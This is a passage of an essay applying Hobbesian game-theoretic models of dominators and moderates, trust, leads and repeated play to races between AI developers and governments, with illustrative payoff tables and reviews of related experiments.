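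Since 2002, philosophers have built several models of what happens when moderates and dominators live together without a sovereign. The models differ on how many dominators it takes to ruin peace for everyone else.

### One moderate and one dominator

Dodds and Shoemaker (2002), in *Why We Can't All Just Get Along*, argue that Hobbes's two kinds of people, dominators and moderates, play different games even when they face each other. The dominator has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and the moderate has the payoffs of an assurance game. They call this combination an assurance dilemma.

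RAND's model gives an example if two developers disagree about the shared catastrophe cost c. The moderate thinks c is 3, so its payoffs are T = 5, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 1. The dominator thinks c is 1, so its payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3. The dominator races whatever happens. If the moderate knows this, it races too, because 3 is better than 1. Each values joint restraint at 6, and neither gets it. (These numbers, like all those that follow, are illustrations and estimate nothing about real developers.)

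In *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, Moehler rejects the assurance dilemma. According to Schaefer and Sohn, he objects that it covers only meetings between a moderate and a dominator. They reply that his own assurance game covers only meetings between two moderates. Eggers avoids both objections by using three games: the prisoner's dilemma for two dominators, the assurance game for two moderates, and the assurance dilemma for a mixed pair.

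Players may not know which of the three games they are in. This makes no difference to dominators, who attack in any case. Eggers thinks it makes little difference to moderates either, because they are already cautious enough to attack one another, and the chance of meeting a dominator gives them another reason to. But a less cautious moderate might hold back if it were at least two-thirds sure that the other player would too. If moderates could rely on each other, it could then hold back with a stranger as long as dominators made up no more than a third of the population, so a few dominators would do little harm.

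Dodds and Shoemaker also say that the assurance dilemma explains why the sovereign is important as a source of information. In the example, an authority that could do nothing but tell players whom they were facing would still do some good, because two moderates who learned that they were both moderates could stop preparing to fight.

### Learning from bad experiences

The calculation assumed that moderates can rely on each other, but they may learn from experience not to. Vanderschraaf (2006), in *War or peace?*, argues that once players differ, nobody can deduce what they will do without unrealistic assumptions about what they all know. He instead simulates a population of players who start without this shared knowledge and change their behaviour as they learn from repeated encounters. In the simulation, a few dominators gradually lead everyone else to imitate them.

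In a simpler example, five players in a hundred are dominators, so 95% of the population is peaceful at first. Ten nervous moderates hold back only if at least 97% of the others seem peaceful, so they attack, and the peaceful share falls to 85%. Twenty more moderates need 90%, so they attack too, and the share falls to 65%. The remaining 65 need two-thirds, so they also attack. If the group of twenty had needed only 80%, the attacks would have stopped spreading with 85 players still at peace.

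Schaefer and Sohn report that any share of dominators, however small, produces war in Vanderschraaf's model, at least for a wide range of settings. Vanderschraaf is more guarded, finding that the population can settle into peace or war depending on where it starts, and concluding that war is inevitable "in most realistic circumstances". Schaefer and Sohn add that the simulation can end in war even without dominators if moderates often attack by accident. This is a worry for AI because a rival might mistake an accident for a deliberate breach.

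Schaefer and Sohn object that a simulation shows only what happened in the cases someone ran, whereas Hobbes wanted a proof. They also doubt that people learn in such a short-sighted way. The model has another weakness when applied to AI, because it depends on repeated encounters. Developers often face each other over choices such as how long to test a product before releasing it, and a few hasty releases could teach all of them to be hasty. But a government deciding whether to build superintelligence may have only one chance, and it has to reason about its rival without having seen that rival make the same choice.

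### The cost of trusting the wrong player

In Hun Chung's 2015 model, as Schaefer and Sohn describe it, players reason in this way. There are two types of player, and each player estimates how likely the other is to be a dominator. Chung proves that war is the only equilibrium if dominators are common enough. He also proves that this holds even when dominators are very rare, if people value their own lives highly enough.

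The two conditions are connected, because the worse it is to trust a dominator, the fewer dominators it takes to make trust unreasonable. With T = 5, R = 6 and P = 3, trust is reasonable for a moderate if the share of dominators is at most 1/(4 − S), where S is the payoff from trusting a dominator. That limit is a third when S is 1, 10% when S is −6, and 1% when S is −96. In all three cases, the moderates would still rather live at peace with each other than exploit anyone.

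Schaefer and Sohn think Chung cannot set the value of life as high as he likes. Hobbes calls death the greatest of evils, but he also writes that the pains of life can be so great that people count death among the goods. Someone who valued life without limit would never take any risk for anyone else, which conflicts with Chung's view that Hobbes's people are not purely selfish. If the value of life has a limit, war becomes inevitable only when dominators make up a definite, though perhaps small, share of the population.

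In AI, fear of conquest by a rival has this effect on trust, but fear of an uncontrolled superintelligence does not necessarily have it, because that fear lowers both P and S.

### How trust unravels

Schaefer and Sohn's own model doesn't sharply divide players into two types. Two strangers play for money or some other resource. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

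These amounts are in the order of a prisoner's dilemma, but they are not yet payoffs, because the players also care how they compare with each other. Each has a level of modesty, α, which measures how much that player dislikes unequal results. If α is zero or more, the player's payoff is the amount received minus α times the difference between the two amounts. A player with a negative α enjoys being ahead, in the same way as a country that puts a positive weight g on its standing. For a modest player the payoffs are:

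- T = 3 − 3α
- R = 2
- P = 1
- S = −3α

Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2p − 3α(1 − p) on average, and defecting is worth (3 − 3α)p + (1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when 6αp is at least 1 + 3α, or

p ≥ 1/2 + 1/(6α).

No player cooperates unless the other player is more than 50% likely to cooperate. The more modest a player is, the less assurance they need above that minimum.

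| Modesty (α) | T | R | P | S | Probability required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −3 | 2 | 1 | −6 | 58% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 83% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2 | 1 | −0.3 | Never cooperates |

Players with α below 1/3 defect whatever they expect others to do, because T is higher than R for them. They are dominators in the usual sense, though Schaefer and Sohn reserve the word for players with a negative α, who enjoy being ahead. Schaefer and Sohn consider it a strength of the model that players who dislike inequality a little, but like the extra money more, are enough to cause war without any such dominators.

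Each player knows how α varies in the population, but not the α of the person they meet. In Schaefer and Sohn's first case, every value from 1/3 to 1 is equally common. If everyone cooperates, p is 1. That is high enough for even the most demanding player to cooperate, so full cooperation is an equilibrium. Full defection is also an equilibrium, as it is in any assurance game.

In the second case, the range of α starts at 0.2. One player in six has an α below 1/3 and will certainly defect, so at most 83% can cooperate. That is not enough for anyone whose α is below 0.5. Everybody can work this out and expects those players to defect too, which leaves at most 62.5%. Even the most modest players, with α = 1, need 67%, so nobody cooperates. Schaefer and Sohn compare this to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, where buyers who cannot recognise bad cars pay less for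 any car, so sellers of good cars withdraw.

The players do all of this reasoning before anyone has attacked. In Vanderschraaf's simulation, players learn to fight from experience, but here they can end up at war without ever meeting a dominator. Schaefer and Sohn prove that the same thing happens however little the range extends below 1/3, so a tiny share of dominators is enough to destroy all cooperation.

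When dominators are very rare, the proof requires players to reason through many rounds. If 1% of the population are dominators, cooperation disappears only after twelve rounds of this reasoning, and about 97% of players would still cooperate after three. War follows only if players are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know it, and so on for about twelve levels. A population that reasoned through fewer rounds could remain mostly at peace.

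### When cooperation survives

Full cooperation in the first case is also unusually fragile, because many players are close to the most demanding end of the range. If the share who cooperate falls from 100% to 99%, about another 1% no longer have enough assurance and drop out. That makes roughly another 1% drop out, and the losses never stop.

If the range runs up to 2 instead of 1, players are more spread out, so fewer are close to giving up. A fall of one percentage point then makes only about 0.4% of players drop out, their departure leads even fewer to do the same, and the process stops. The next table gives the largest share of players who can cooperate in equilibrium when all values of α in the range are equally common.

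| Range of α | Share of dominators | Largest share who can cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 to 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.2 to 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 0.3 to 2 | 2% | 97% |
| 0.2 to 2 | 7% | 83% |
| 0.1 to 2 | 12% | 0% |

When the range runs up to 2, the damage stays roughly in proportion to the number of dominators while they are few. At about 8% dominators, around 80% of the population still cooperates, but with slightly more dominators cooperation suddenly disappears. The result that any dominators at all are enough to cause war therefore depends on who else is in the population. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge that some mixtures allow partial cooperation. They say their result holds, roughly, when the population is not too altruistic, and they think Hobbes believed something similar. A critic of Hobbes could accept that dominators exist but reject this further assumption about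 human nature.

Trust can break down in the same way between two governments that differ in how dangerous they think AI is. In RAND's model, a government with a danger estimate of c holds back only if it sees at least a 2/c probability that its rival will too, so it always races if c is below 2. Suppose neither government knows the other's estimate, but both know that any value between 2 and 4 is equally likely. Both can then hold back in equilibrium. If the range is instead 1.9 to 4, neither will hold back, even if both estimates are 4 and each government would need only a 50% chance that the other holds back. But if the range is 1.9 to 8, each government can hold back unless its own estimate is below about 2.05, so any given government has a 98% chance of holding back. A government that is barely willing to hold back does nearly as much damage as one that is determined to race, because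 a little doubt is enough to make it race. It therefore helps both to persuade the least worried governments that AI is dangerous and to raise hesitant governments' estimates well above 2.

### More rivals

These models pair each player with one other, while an AI developer faces several rivals at once and, as in the stag hunt, needs more confidence in each when there are more of them. Suppose that one reckless rival is enough to spoil restraint for everyone, that the developer needs to be two-thirds sure that none is reckless, that the rivals are reckless or not independently of each other, and that all the careful ones will hold back. With n rivals, the chance that any given one is reckless can then be no more than

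1 − (2/3)^(1/n).

The first row of the table gives this chance for one, four and nine rivals, and the other rows are for less demanding developers.

| Confidence required | One rival | Four rivals | Nine rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds | 33% | 10% | 4% |
| One-half | 50% | 16% | 7% |
| One-quarter | 75% | 29% | 14% |

A developer with nine rivals could think each one 90% likely to be careful and still have good reason to race, because at least one of them may well be reckless.

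The figures for several rivals assume that each is reckless independently of the others, so they are too strict if reckless developers tend to cluster. Developers read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and depend on similar investors, so a belief that the danger is small may spread to many of them or to none. In the extreme case, where either all nine rivals are reckless or none is, a developer can tolerate a 33% chance of recklessness, just as it could with one rival.

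A single reckless developer may also not be enough to make restraint a mistake for the others. One that lacks computing power or skilled staff might race for years without threatening anybody. If restraint remained worthwhile with one reckless rival out of nine, but not with two, the tolerable chance that any given rival is reckless would rise from 4% to about 13%. Limiting what a lone racer can achieve may therefore build as much trust as making developers more careful.

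### How could a developer's type become visible?

Racing is poor evidence of recklessness, because when trust has broken down, even the players who most want to cooperate will defect. Calling an AI company reckless for racing alone would be unfair, and could make things worse by convincing moderates that most of their rivals are reckless.

Better evidence would be an action that careful developers take much more often than reckless ones do. Suppose a developer with four rivals thinks each has a 20% chance of being reckless, twice the chance it can tolerate. One rival publishes a safety policy. If 90% of careful developers and 80% of reckless ones would publish one, the chance that this rival is reckless falls only to 18%. A policy is easy to write, and customers and regulators may expect one from every developer.

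A developer's conduct after an incident may be better evidence of whether it is reckless, because stopping work to investigate takes time and money. If 70% of careful developers would stop and only 20% of reckless ones would, a rival that stops has about a 7% chance of being reckless, which is low enough. A rival that carries on has a 40% chance, so it is still more likely to be careful than reckless.

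But once developers know that others are watching to see who stops, the reckless ones have a reason to stop too. They could do it when they have little to lose by it, for instance when they have no new system ready to release. If 60% of the reckless developers learned to stop, the chance that a developer that stopped was reckless would rise back to 18%. By imitating a careful developer, a reckless one avoids pressure to change and gets its rivals to hold back while it prepares to race.

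Outside auditors can look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as whether a developer tests systems before using them internally, or whether staff objections ever delay a release. They would learn more by arriving unannounced and choosing what to examine than by seeing only what the company has prepared. But a developer that is careful while it has little to gain from racing may stop being careful when it is close to a decisive lead.

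A deposit could make it harmless for a dominator to imitate a moderate. In the first example, the dominator gains 1 by racing against a rival that holds back, since T is 7 and R is 6. Suppose each developer had to hand over a deposit worth more than 1, which it would lose by breaking an agreed limit. The moderate would give up nothing by paying, because it prefers to hold back when its rival does. A dominator that refused to pay would arouse suspicion, and one that paid to look careful would no longer gain by racing against a restrained rival. But somebody has to hold the deposits and decide when a developer has broken the limit, and a careful developer might refuse to take part for fear of a mistaken verdict.

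Talk without any deposit may also help if dominators are rare. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two players who decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Both would almost certainly prefer that neither did, but there is a small chance that a player wants the weapons regardless. Without communication, an arms race is certain under some conditions. If the chance of such a player is small enough, letting the two exchange messages first creates an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens, even though the messages carry no penalty and bind nobody. This is more hopeful than the argument that promises are useless because even a country that plans to race will make them. But players can always ignore what they hear, so there is also an equilibrium in which talk fails.

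### Freeing the rest to cooperate

Most of the damage in Schaefer and Sohn's model comes from moderates who cannot tell whom they are dealing with. When α ranges from 0.2 to 1, nobody can cooperate. If players could see each other's α, any two with an α of at least 1/3 could cooperate, and such pairs make up 69% of the total. The dominators would be as numerous and aggressive as before, but they would prevent cooperation only in their own encounters.

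When a single reckless player can harm everyone, somebody has to restrain that player as well as identify them. But a rule that binds only the dominators leaves little room for error, because in the same example the most demanding moderates would still need to be certain that it worked. If the rule bound everyone with an α below 0.5, a little over a third of the population, the rest would need to be only 83% sure that the person they met would cooperate. They would therefore cooperate even if up to one player in six broke the rule.

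Hobbes's sovereign has power over everybody, but these results suggest that a more limited authority could achieve much of the same effect. The moderates would have little reason to resist it, since it would only stop them from doing things they would rather not do. In AI, the American and Chinese governments could each restrain the most reckless developers at home without any authority above them both. The other developers in both countries would then have less to fear, provided they could see that the other government was really restraining its developers too.

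## What changes when one competitor is ahead?

In the models so far, players can differ in what they want and believe, but they are equally strong. Hobbes also assumes people are roughly equal. He needs this assumption because someone strong enough to be safe would have no reason to strike first out of fear.

### Why Hobbes needs equality

In *De Cive*, Hobbes writes that "they are equalls who can doe equall things one against the other". The greatest thing one person can do to another is to kill him, and human bodies are so fragile that even the weakest person can kill someone twice as strong, for instance while he sleeps.

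The same fragility keeps the war going. *De Cive* argues that victory cannot end a war among equals, because the winner is soon in danger from somebody else. Hobbes thinks it would be a miracle if even the strongest died of old age. *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind* (Hoekstra, 2007) gives two more reasons why differences in ability don't produce a stable ranking: people who are weaker in one respect may be stronger in another, and hardly anyone thinks himself inferior.

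Hobbes expects the stronger side to use its advantage. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, he argues that small bands of people are not secure, because a few extra fighters on one side can decide the outcome and so encourage an attack. A group is large enough only when its enemy has no advantage obvious enough to tempt him to attack. In *De Cive*, Hobbes advises anyone with the upper hand, such as a healthy man facing a sick one, to demand a guarantee of obedience at once. He considers it absurd to let a weak enemy go, since he might come back strong.

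Hobbes argues in chapter 31 that if any man had possessed irresistible power, he would have had no reason not to rule everyone. People had to create a sovereign because nobody was that strong. Hobbes makes this argument to explain God's right to rule, which he derives from God's power rather than from his having created the world. On this account, a lead removes the leader's fear only if it is overwhelming. A smaller lead makes the leader bolder and gives it a reason to hurry, because the advantage may not last.

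### Are AI rivals equal in this sense?

A country can be well ahead of its rival in capability and still be just as vulnerable. The Japanese article *ホッブズにおける人間の平等について* ("On Human Equality in Hobbes") reads Hobbes's equality as a shared vulnerability to violence, which people overlook in daily life because they are busy seeking superiority. Comparisons of AI systems by test scores or computing power measure capability, not how much harm the weaker side could do to the stronger.

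The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so whichever is behind in AI could still devastate the other, unless AI made those weapons useless. The country that is behind could also try to sabotage the leader's data centres. By Hobbes's standard, the two governments are equals for now, whatever the gap between their best models.

Two American companies share a government, so the one that falls behind may lose customers, staff and investors but need not fear an attack by the one ahead. Its reasons for catching up are closer to competition than to diffidence.

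Some developers publish open models, which anyone can download and run. Even if the best open model trails the best closed one, every newcomer can start from it. This limits how far behind a determined competitor has to be, and so can make developers more equal in capability. Open release can also make everyone more vulnerable, because it gives people who could never have trained such a model some of its power to do harm.

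AI also creates a kind of equality that Hobbes did not consider. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, a trailing developer that carelessly built one could kill people in the leading country as easily as people in its own. Hobbes's weak man has to plot to kill the strong one, but this developer could do it by accident. Threats of retaliation would do little to prevent that, because the developer would not be planning an attack.

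### Why a leader may gain less by racing

With A = 10, B = 2 and c = 1, two equal countries in RAND's model are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that one country is ahead, and has a 90% chance of coming first if both make the same choice. Its chance rises to 97% if it races alone and falls to 70% if the follower races alone. (These numbers, like the others below, are illustrations and estimate nothing about real countries.)

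| Country | T | R | P | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | 8.76 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Follower | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.24 |

Racing against a restrained rival adds only seven percentage points to the leader's chance of winning. That is worth 0.56, less than the shared loss of 1, so the leader would rather both held back. The follower gains twenty points, worth 1.6, so it races. The leader has the payoffs of an assurance game and the follower those of a prisoner's dilemma, a combination Dodds and Shoemaker call an assurance dilemma. But the leader is a moderate here only because it is ahead, since the two countries want the same things and agree about the danger.

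Both countries still race, because the leader's payoff is 8.2 from racing and 6.6 from holding back. Holding back while the follower races would not make the leader safer, because in RAND's model one racer creates as much danger as two. If the danger depended on how carefully the winner had worked, a leader could reduce it by going slowly and still winning.

### A leader and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues make this assumption in a model of two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. It has four variables:

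- The capability gap, Δ, combines advantages such as computing power, research progress and national income. It is zero when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, lies between 0 and 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, falls on both states. If C is 2, a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
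- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much the gap tells anyone about who will win.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses and wins keeps control. Racing against a state that pauses helps as much as an extra 0.15 of capability. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of a disaster of this size, though they warn that such estimates are very uncertain.

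The next table applies their formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Gap (Δ) | Leader's chance at equal pace | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 | C = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | Both race | Trust problem | Trust problem | Trust problem |
| 0.1 | 73% | Both race | Both race | Trust problem | Both pause |
| 0.2 | 88% | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
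| 0.3 | 95% | Leader pauses, laggard races | Leader pauses, laggard races | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call joint racing "Preemption" and joint pausing "Safe Harmony". Their "Trust" is an assurance game, and in "Subversion" the leader pauses while the laggard races.

The amount of trust the states need varies widely within the assurance game. At parity with C = 2, the payoffs are T = 0.45, R = 0.50, P = 0.13 and S = −0.06, so a state must be about 79% sure that its rival will pause before it pauses too. With C = 5, it needs to be only about 20% sure.

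When C is 2, two evenly matched states could both pause if they trusted each other, but with a gap of 0.1 they both race. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27% to 62%, which outweighs the added danger. The leader would prefer to pause if the laggard did too, but pausing while the laggard raced would cut its own chance of winning from 73% to 38%, so it races as well.

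With a gap of 0.2, the leader can pause and still have a 62% chance of winning. Pausing lowers the chance of disaster from 15%, if both race, to about 6%, because a disaster can then happen only if the laggard wins. The leader gives up part of its lead to make the world safer, and the laggard takes advantage. Hobbes gives the stronger side no such reason to hold back, since the weapons in his story don't endanger the side that holds them.

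When states are evenly matched, joint racing remains stable until C reaches about 8.9, a higher threshold than at any other gap. In this respect, Roussel and colleagues are right that the temptation to race peaks at parity. But joint pausing is also stable at parity once C is above about 1.6, so evenly matched states that trust each other can avoid the race. States may not have that option when one has a modest lead. On these settings, racing is the only stable outcome over the widest range of C, up to about 3.1, when the leader has a 79% chance of winning.

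### What moves states from one outcome to another

A smaller prize makes pausing easier for both sides. With a gap of 0.2 and C = 2, the laggard would join the leader's pause if W fell below about 0.66, which would make a safe defeat worth at least a third as much as a safe win. With a gap of 0.1, lowering W to 0.7 would turn a certain race into a trust problem.

If a disaster would be harmful enough, both states pause, whatever the gap between them. When C, the harm from disaster, is above about 8.9, even level states pause without needing to trust each other. The August 2026 essay on the stag hunt treated a ratio of nine to one between catastrophe and victory as conservative, and that ratio would be just above the threshold here.

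States act on how much harm they expect, and Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly expect a lot. They point to the open letter of March 2023, in which over 30,000 people called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that November, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. These show concern but are weak evidence that any government would give up a lead. Most of the official action that Roussel and colleagues list dates from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration declared that the United States must win the AI race.

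Uncertainty also favours pausing in this model. If σ doubles to 0.2, two evenly matched states both pause once C is above about 2.2, because the extra speed from racing is less likely to decide who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so σ measures doubt about who will build it first. A government that doubted anyone could build superintelligence would face a different choice.

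In the formulas, somebody wins even when both states pause, so pausing amounts to going slowly with full precautions, as restraint does in RAND's model. A leader that stopped altogether would not keep a 62% chance of winning against a laggard that carried on. The result therefore supports slowing down more than it supports stopping alone.

Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. In the model, the race ends when one state succeeds, although the loser might still build an uncontrolled system. Both states know the size of the gap and agree about C. A laggard that thought the danger was smaller would race in more cases than the table shows. The model also uses the same value, 0.15, for both the risk and the speed of racing, so it cannot describe a dangerous shortcut that saves hardly any time.

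### Do people take more risks when they are behind?

Roussel and colleagues assume that a laggard calculates its best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han observed what people did when they were behind. They matched online participants in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology. Unsafe development paid more in every round and moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players did not know when it would end.

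Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, but a setback could wipe out everything that player had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, to predict how they played. They did not. (The 10% group was a later addition.)

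They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being a step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant when the analysis took account of a player's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, being ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of another unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han chose these analyses after their predictions had failed, so another experiment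 would have to confirm the results. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition.

The game's rules may explain part of the pattern. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player far behind ran no risk by choosing unsafe development unless they caught up. That choice also earned them 1.4 more points in every round, so they had a reason to make it even if they didn't fear falling behind.

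In a race to superintelligence, a laggard that caught up and lost control would harm everyone, and it would also suffer if a competitor lost control. Roussel and colleagues find that when this shared harm is great enough, laggards stop racing against a leader that pauses. The experiment, in which the risk was private, is closer to a commercial race where a defective product ruins only the company that sells it.

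Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven language models as players. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The models did not all respond to being behind in the same way. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when last and 20% when leading. When prompted to play an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it did so 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading.

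Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and they show that a model can make a plausible move without understanding the game. In a separate test, an older and smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. These results are poor evidence of how governments or companies would behave, but they would matter if either took advice from such systems on how fast to go.

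### Using a lead to slow down

A leader can slow down and remain the favourite only if its lead is large enough. In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing while the laggard keeps racing sets the leader back as much as losing 0.15 of capability. A leader that paused with a lead of 0.1 would become less likely to win than the laggard, while one with a lead of 0.2 would remain the favourite. A government that overestimated its lead could pause and lose the race to a less careful rival.

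A lead can lower the chance of disaster, but sprinting now to be careful later carries its own risks. With C = 2, the chance of disaster is 15% if two level states both race, and about 6% if one is 0.2 ahead and pauses. Two level states that both paused would face no such danger in the model, but a sprint would give up that possibility. A state that started level would also have to pass through the smaller gaps, where both sides race, and the other state might win first.

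The laggard's response depends on what it expects to lose. If the leader guaranteed it access to the technology and did not threaten its security, W would be lower and the laggard might pause too. But in *De Cive*, Hobbes advises the stronger side to demand obedience while it can. A laggard that expects the leader to follow this advice will put W close to 1 and try hardest to catch up just when the leader is far enough ahead to slow down.

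Information about the gap can also do harm. According to Roussel and colleagues, in an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competitors who know too much about each other's progress cut more corners on safety. Roussel and colleagues expect that states would likewise find it easier to pause if they were less sure who was ahead. This complicates the case for inspection. Ideally, inspectors would report whether a rival was keeping to the agreed pace without revealing how far it had got, but they may need to examine its most advanced systems to tell.

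## Could rivals who meet again and again restrain each other without a sovereign?

In most of the models so far, players choose only once. Real developers choose again every month, and each can see some of what the others did last time. A country that races now may lose the restraint its rival would have shown later. If that loss is large enough, two countries with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma could hold back for years without anyone forcing them to.

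### Hobbes's answer to the Foole

Hobbes comes close to the idea that repeated dealings can restrain rivals when he answers the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever it pays. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he replies that nobody in a condition of war can hope to defend himself without allies, who help each other because each expects the same protection in return. Someone who breaks his word shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies, so no group formed for defence would accept him except by mistake, and it is not reasonable to stake his life on other people's mistakes. If the group throws him out, he dies. Hobbes admits that a cheat may get away with it, but he thinks a lucky result does not make the decision wise.

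Hobbes limits his reply to covenants where one side has already performed, or where some power can make the other side perform. It explains why the second party should keep its word, but not why anyone should go first.

David Hume later described the problem of going first with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer helped today would have no reason to return the help tomorrow, so his neighbour refuses and both lose their harvests. If they expect to be neighbours for many years, each has a reason to return help, because he will need it again at the next harvest. Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, thinks the most natural reading of Hobbes's reply also relies on repeated dealings, and that people keep covenants with anyone who has never cheated a cooperative partner and refuse to perform for anyone who has.

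Other philosophers have applied repeated play to the state of nature itself. Moehler's *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* cites Gregory Kavka as one who modelled it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Kavka argued that attacking first is not always rational, because an attacker shows himself to be especially dangerous and gives others a reason to eliminate him before anyone else. Iain McLean, in *The Social Contract in Leviathan and the Prisoner's Dilemma Supergame* (1981), asked whether indefinite repetition could explain why people would keep an agreement to obey a sovereign. If it can, that creates a new problem for Hobbes, because concern for their future dealings might also lead people to keep an agreement not to attack each other, and then they would not need the sovereign.

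Moehler denies that individuals in the state of nature punish each other in this way, and leaves permanent punishment to the sovereign. *Hobbes' Reply to the fool* criticises the rival accounts of the reply by Kavka and Jean Hampton, but still defends Hobbes's claim that keeping covenants is rational.

### How much must the future matter?

Suppose two countries receive the payoffs from RAND's one-shot model in every round: 7 for racing alone, 6 for joint restraint, 5 for joint racing and 3 for restraint alone. As before, these numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Each country holds back until the other races once, and then races forever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

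Let δ be the weight that a country gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if the country is impatient, or if it thinks the rivalry may end before the next round. A country that cheats gets 7 instead of 6 now, a gain of 1. In every later round it gets 5 instead of 6, a loss of 1. The later rounds together have a weight of δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore doesn't pay if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means that δ is at least one half. For any payoffs in the order of a prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

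δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In this example, the next round must weigh at least half as much as the present one.

The threat is believable because a country that expects its rival to race gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. It would not be believable in the game of chicken with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 3, because a country facing a rival that always raced would get 3 by giving way and only 2 by racing.

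Racing in every round is still an equilibrium, however much the future matters. As Vanderschraaf notes, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country chooses between the grim trigger and always racing. A country that uses the trigger against a rival that always races loses 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. With these payoffs, the trigger is worth using only if the country is at least 2(1 − δ) sure that its rival is using it too. That is 80% if δ is 0.6 and 20% if δ is 0.9, so the countries need less trust when the future matters more, but they always need some.

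### Punishment that hurts the punisher

After one breach, a grim trigger leaves both countries with 5 in every later round, although they could have 6 if they forgave the breach and cooperated again. But if they expect to forgive each other, the threat deters neither of them. In the AI race, the punisher also helps prolong the shared danger, because everyone bears the loss c for as long as anyone races.

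Mistakes make permanent punishment worse still. If inspectors raise a false alarm in one round out of twenty, restraint will last only about twenty rounds on average. Vanderschraaf argues that if people never forgave a breach, everyone would eventually commit one and all cooperation would stop.

Hobbes's own laws of nature also count against the threat of endless racing. The sixth law requires people to pardon those who repent and give security for their future conduct. The seventh allows punishment only to correct the offender or guide others. A government might defend the threat as guidance for others, but continuing to race against a rival that had stopped and let inspectors in would break the sixth law.

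Vanderschraaf prefers a more forgiving rule that he takes from the economist Robert Sugden. A cheat regains good standing by cooperating for a set number of rounds while the other side does not. If one round is enough, a country that cheats gets 7, then 3 while it holds back and its rival races, and then 6 again. It gains 1 by cheating and loses 3 a round later. Accepting the punishment is the harder step. If the cheat raced instead of making amends, it would get 5 rather than 3, but it would face the same punishment a round later and get 3 instead of 6. It therefore accepts only if the next round weighs at least two-thirds as much as the present one (3δ ≥ 2).

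That is more than the half that a grim trigger requires, but this punishment ends. The punisher gets 7 while it lasts, so the punisher has no reason to spare the cheat. Between AI rivals, the cheat would have to go slowly while the other caught up. A government might accept that early in the race, but would be much less likely to if it thought the next round could decide the outcome.

### When any round may be the last

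Repetition also stops restraining people if everyone knows when it will end. Vanderschraaf reports this objection, which Kavka raised and Brian Skyrms refined. Suppose everyone knows that nobody will live to make more than a million covenants. In the last one, there is no future cooperation to protect, so rational people cheat. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the one before, so they cheat there too, and so on back to the first.

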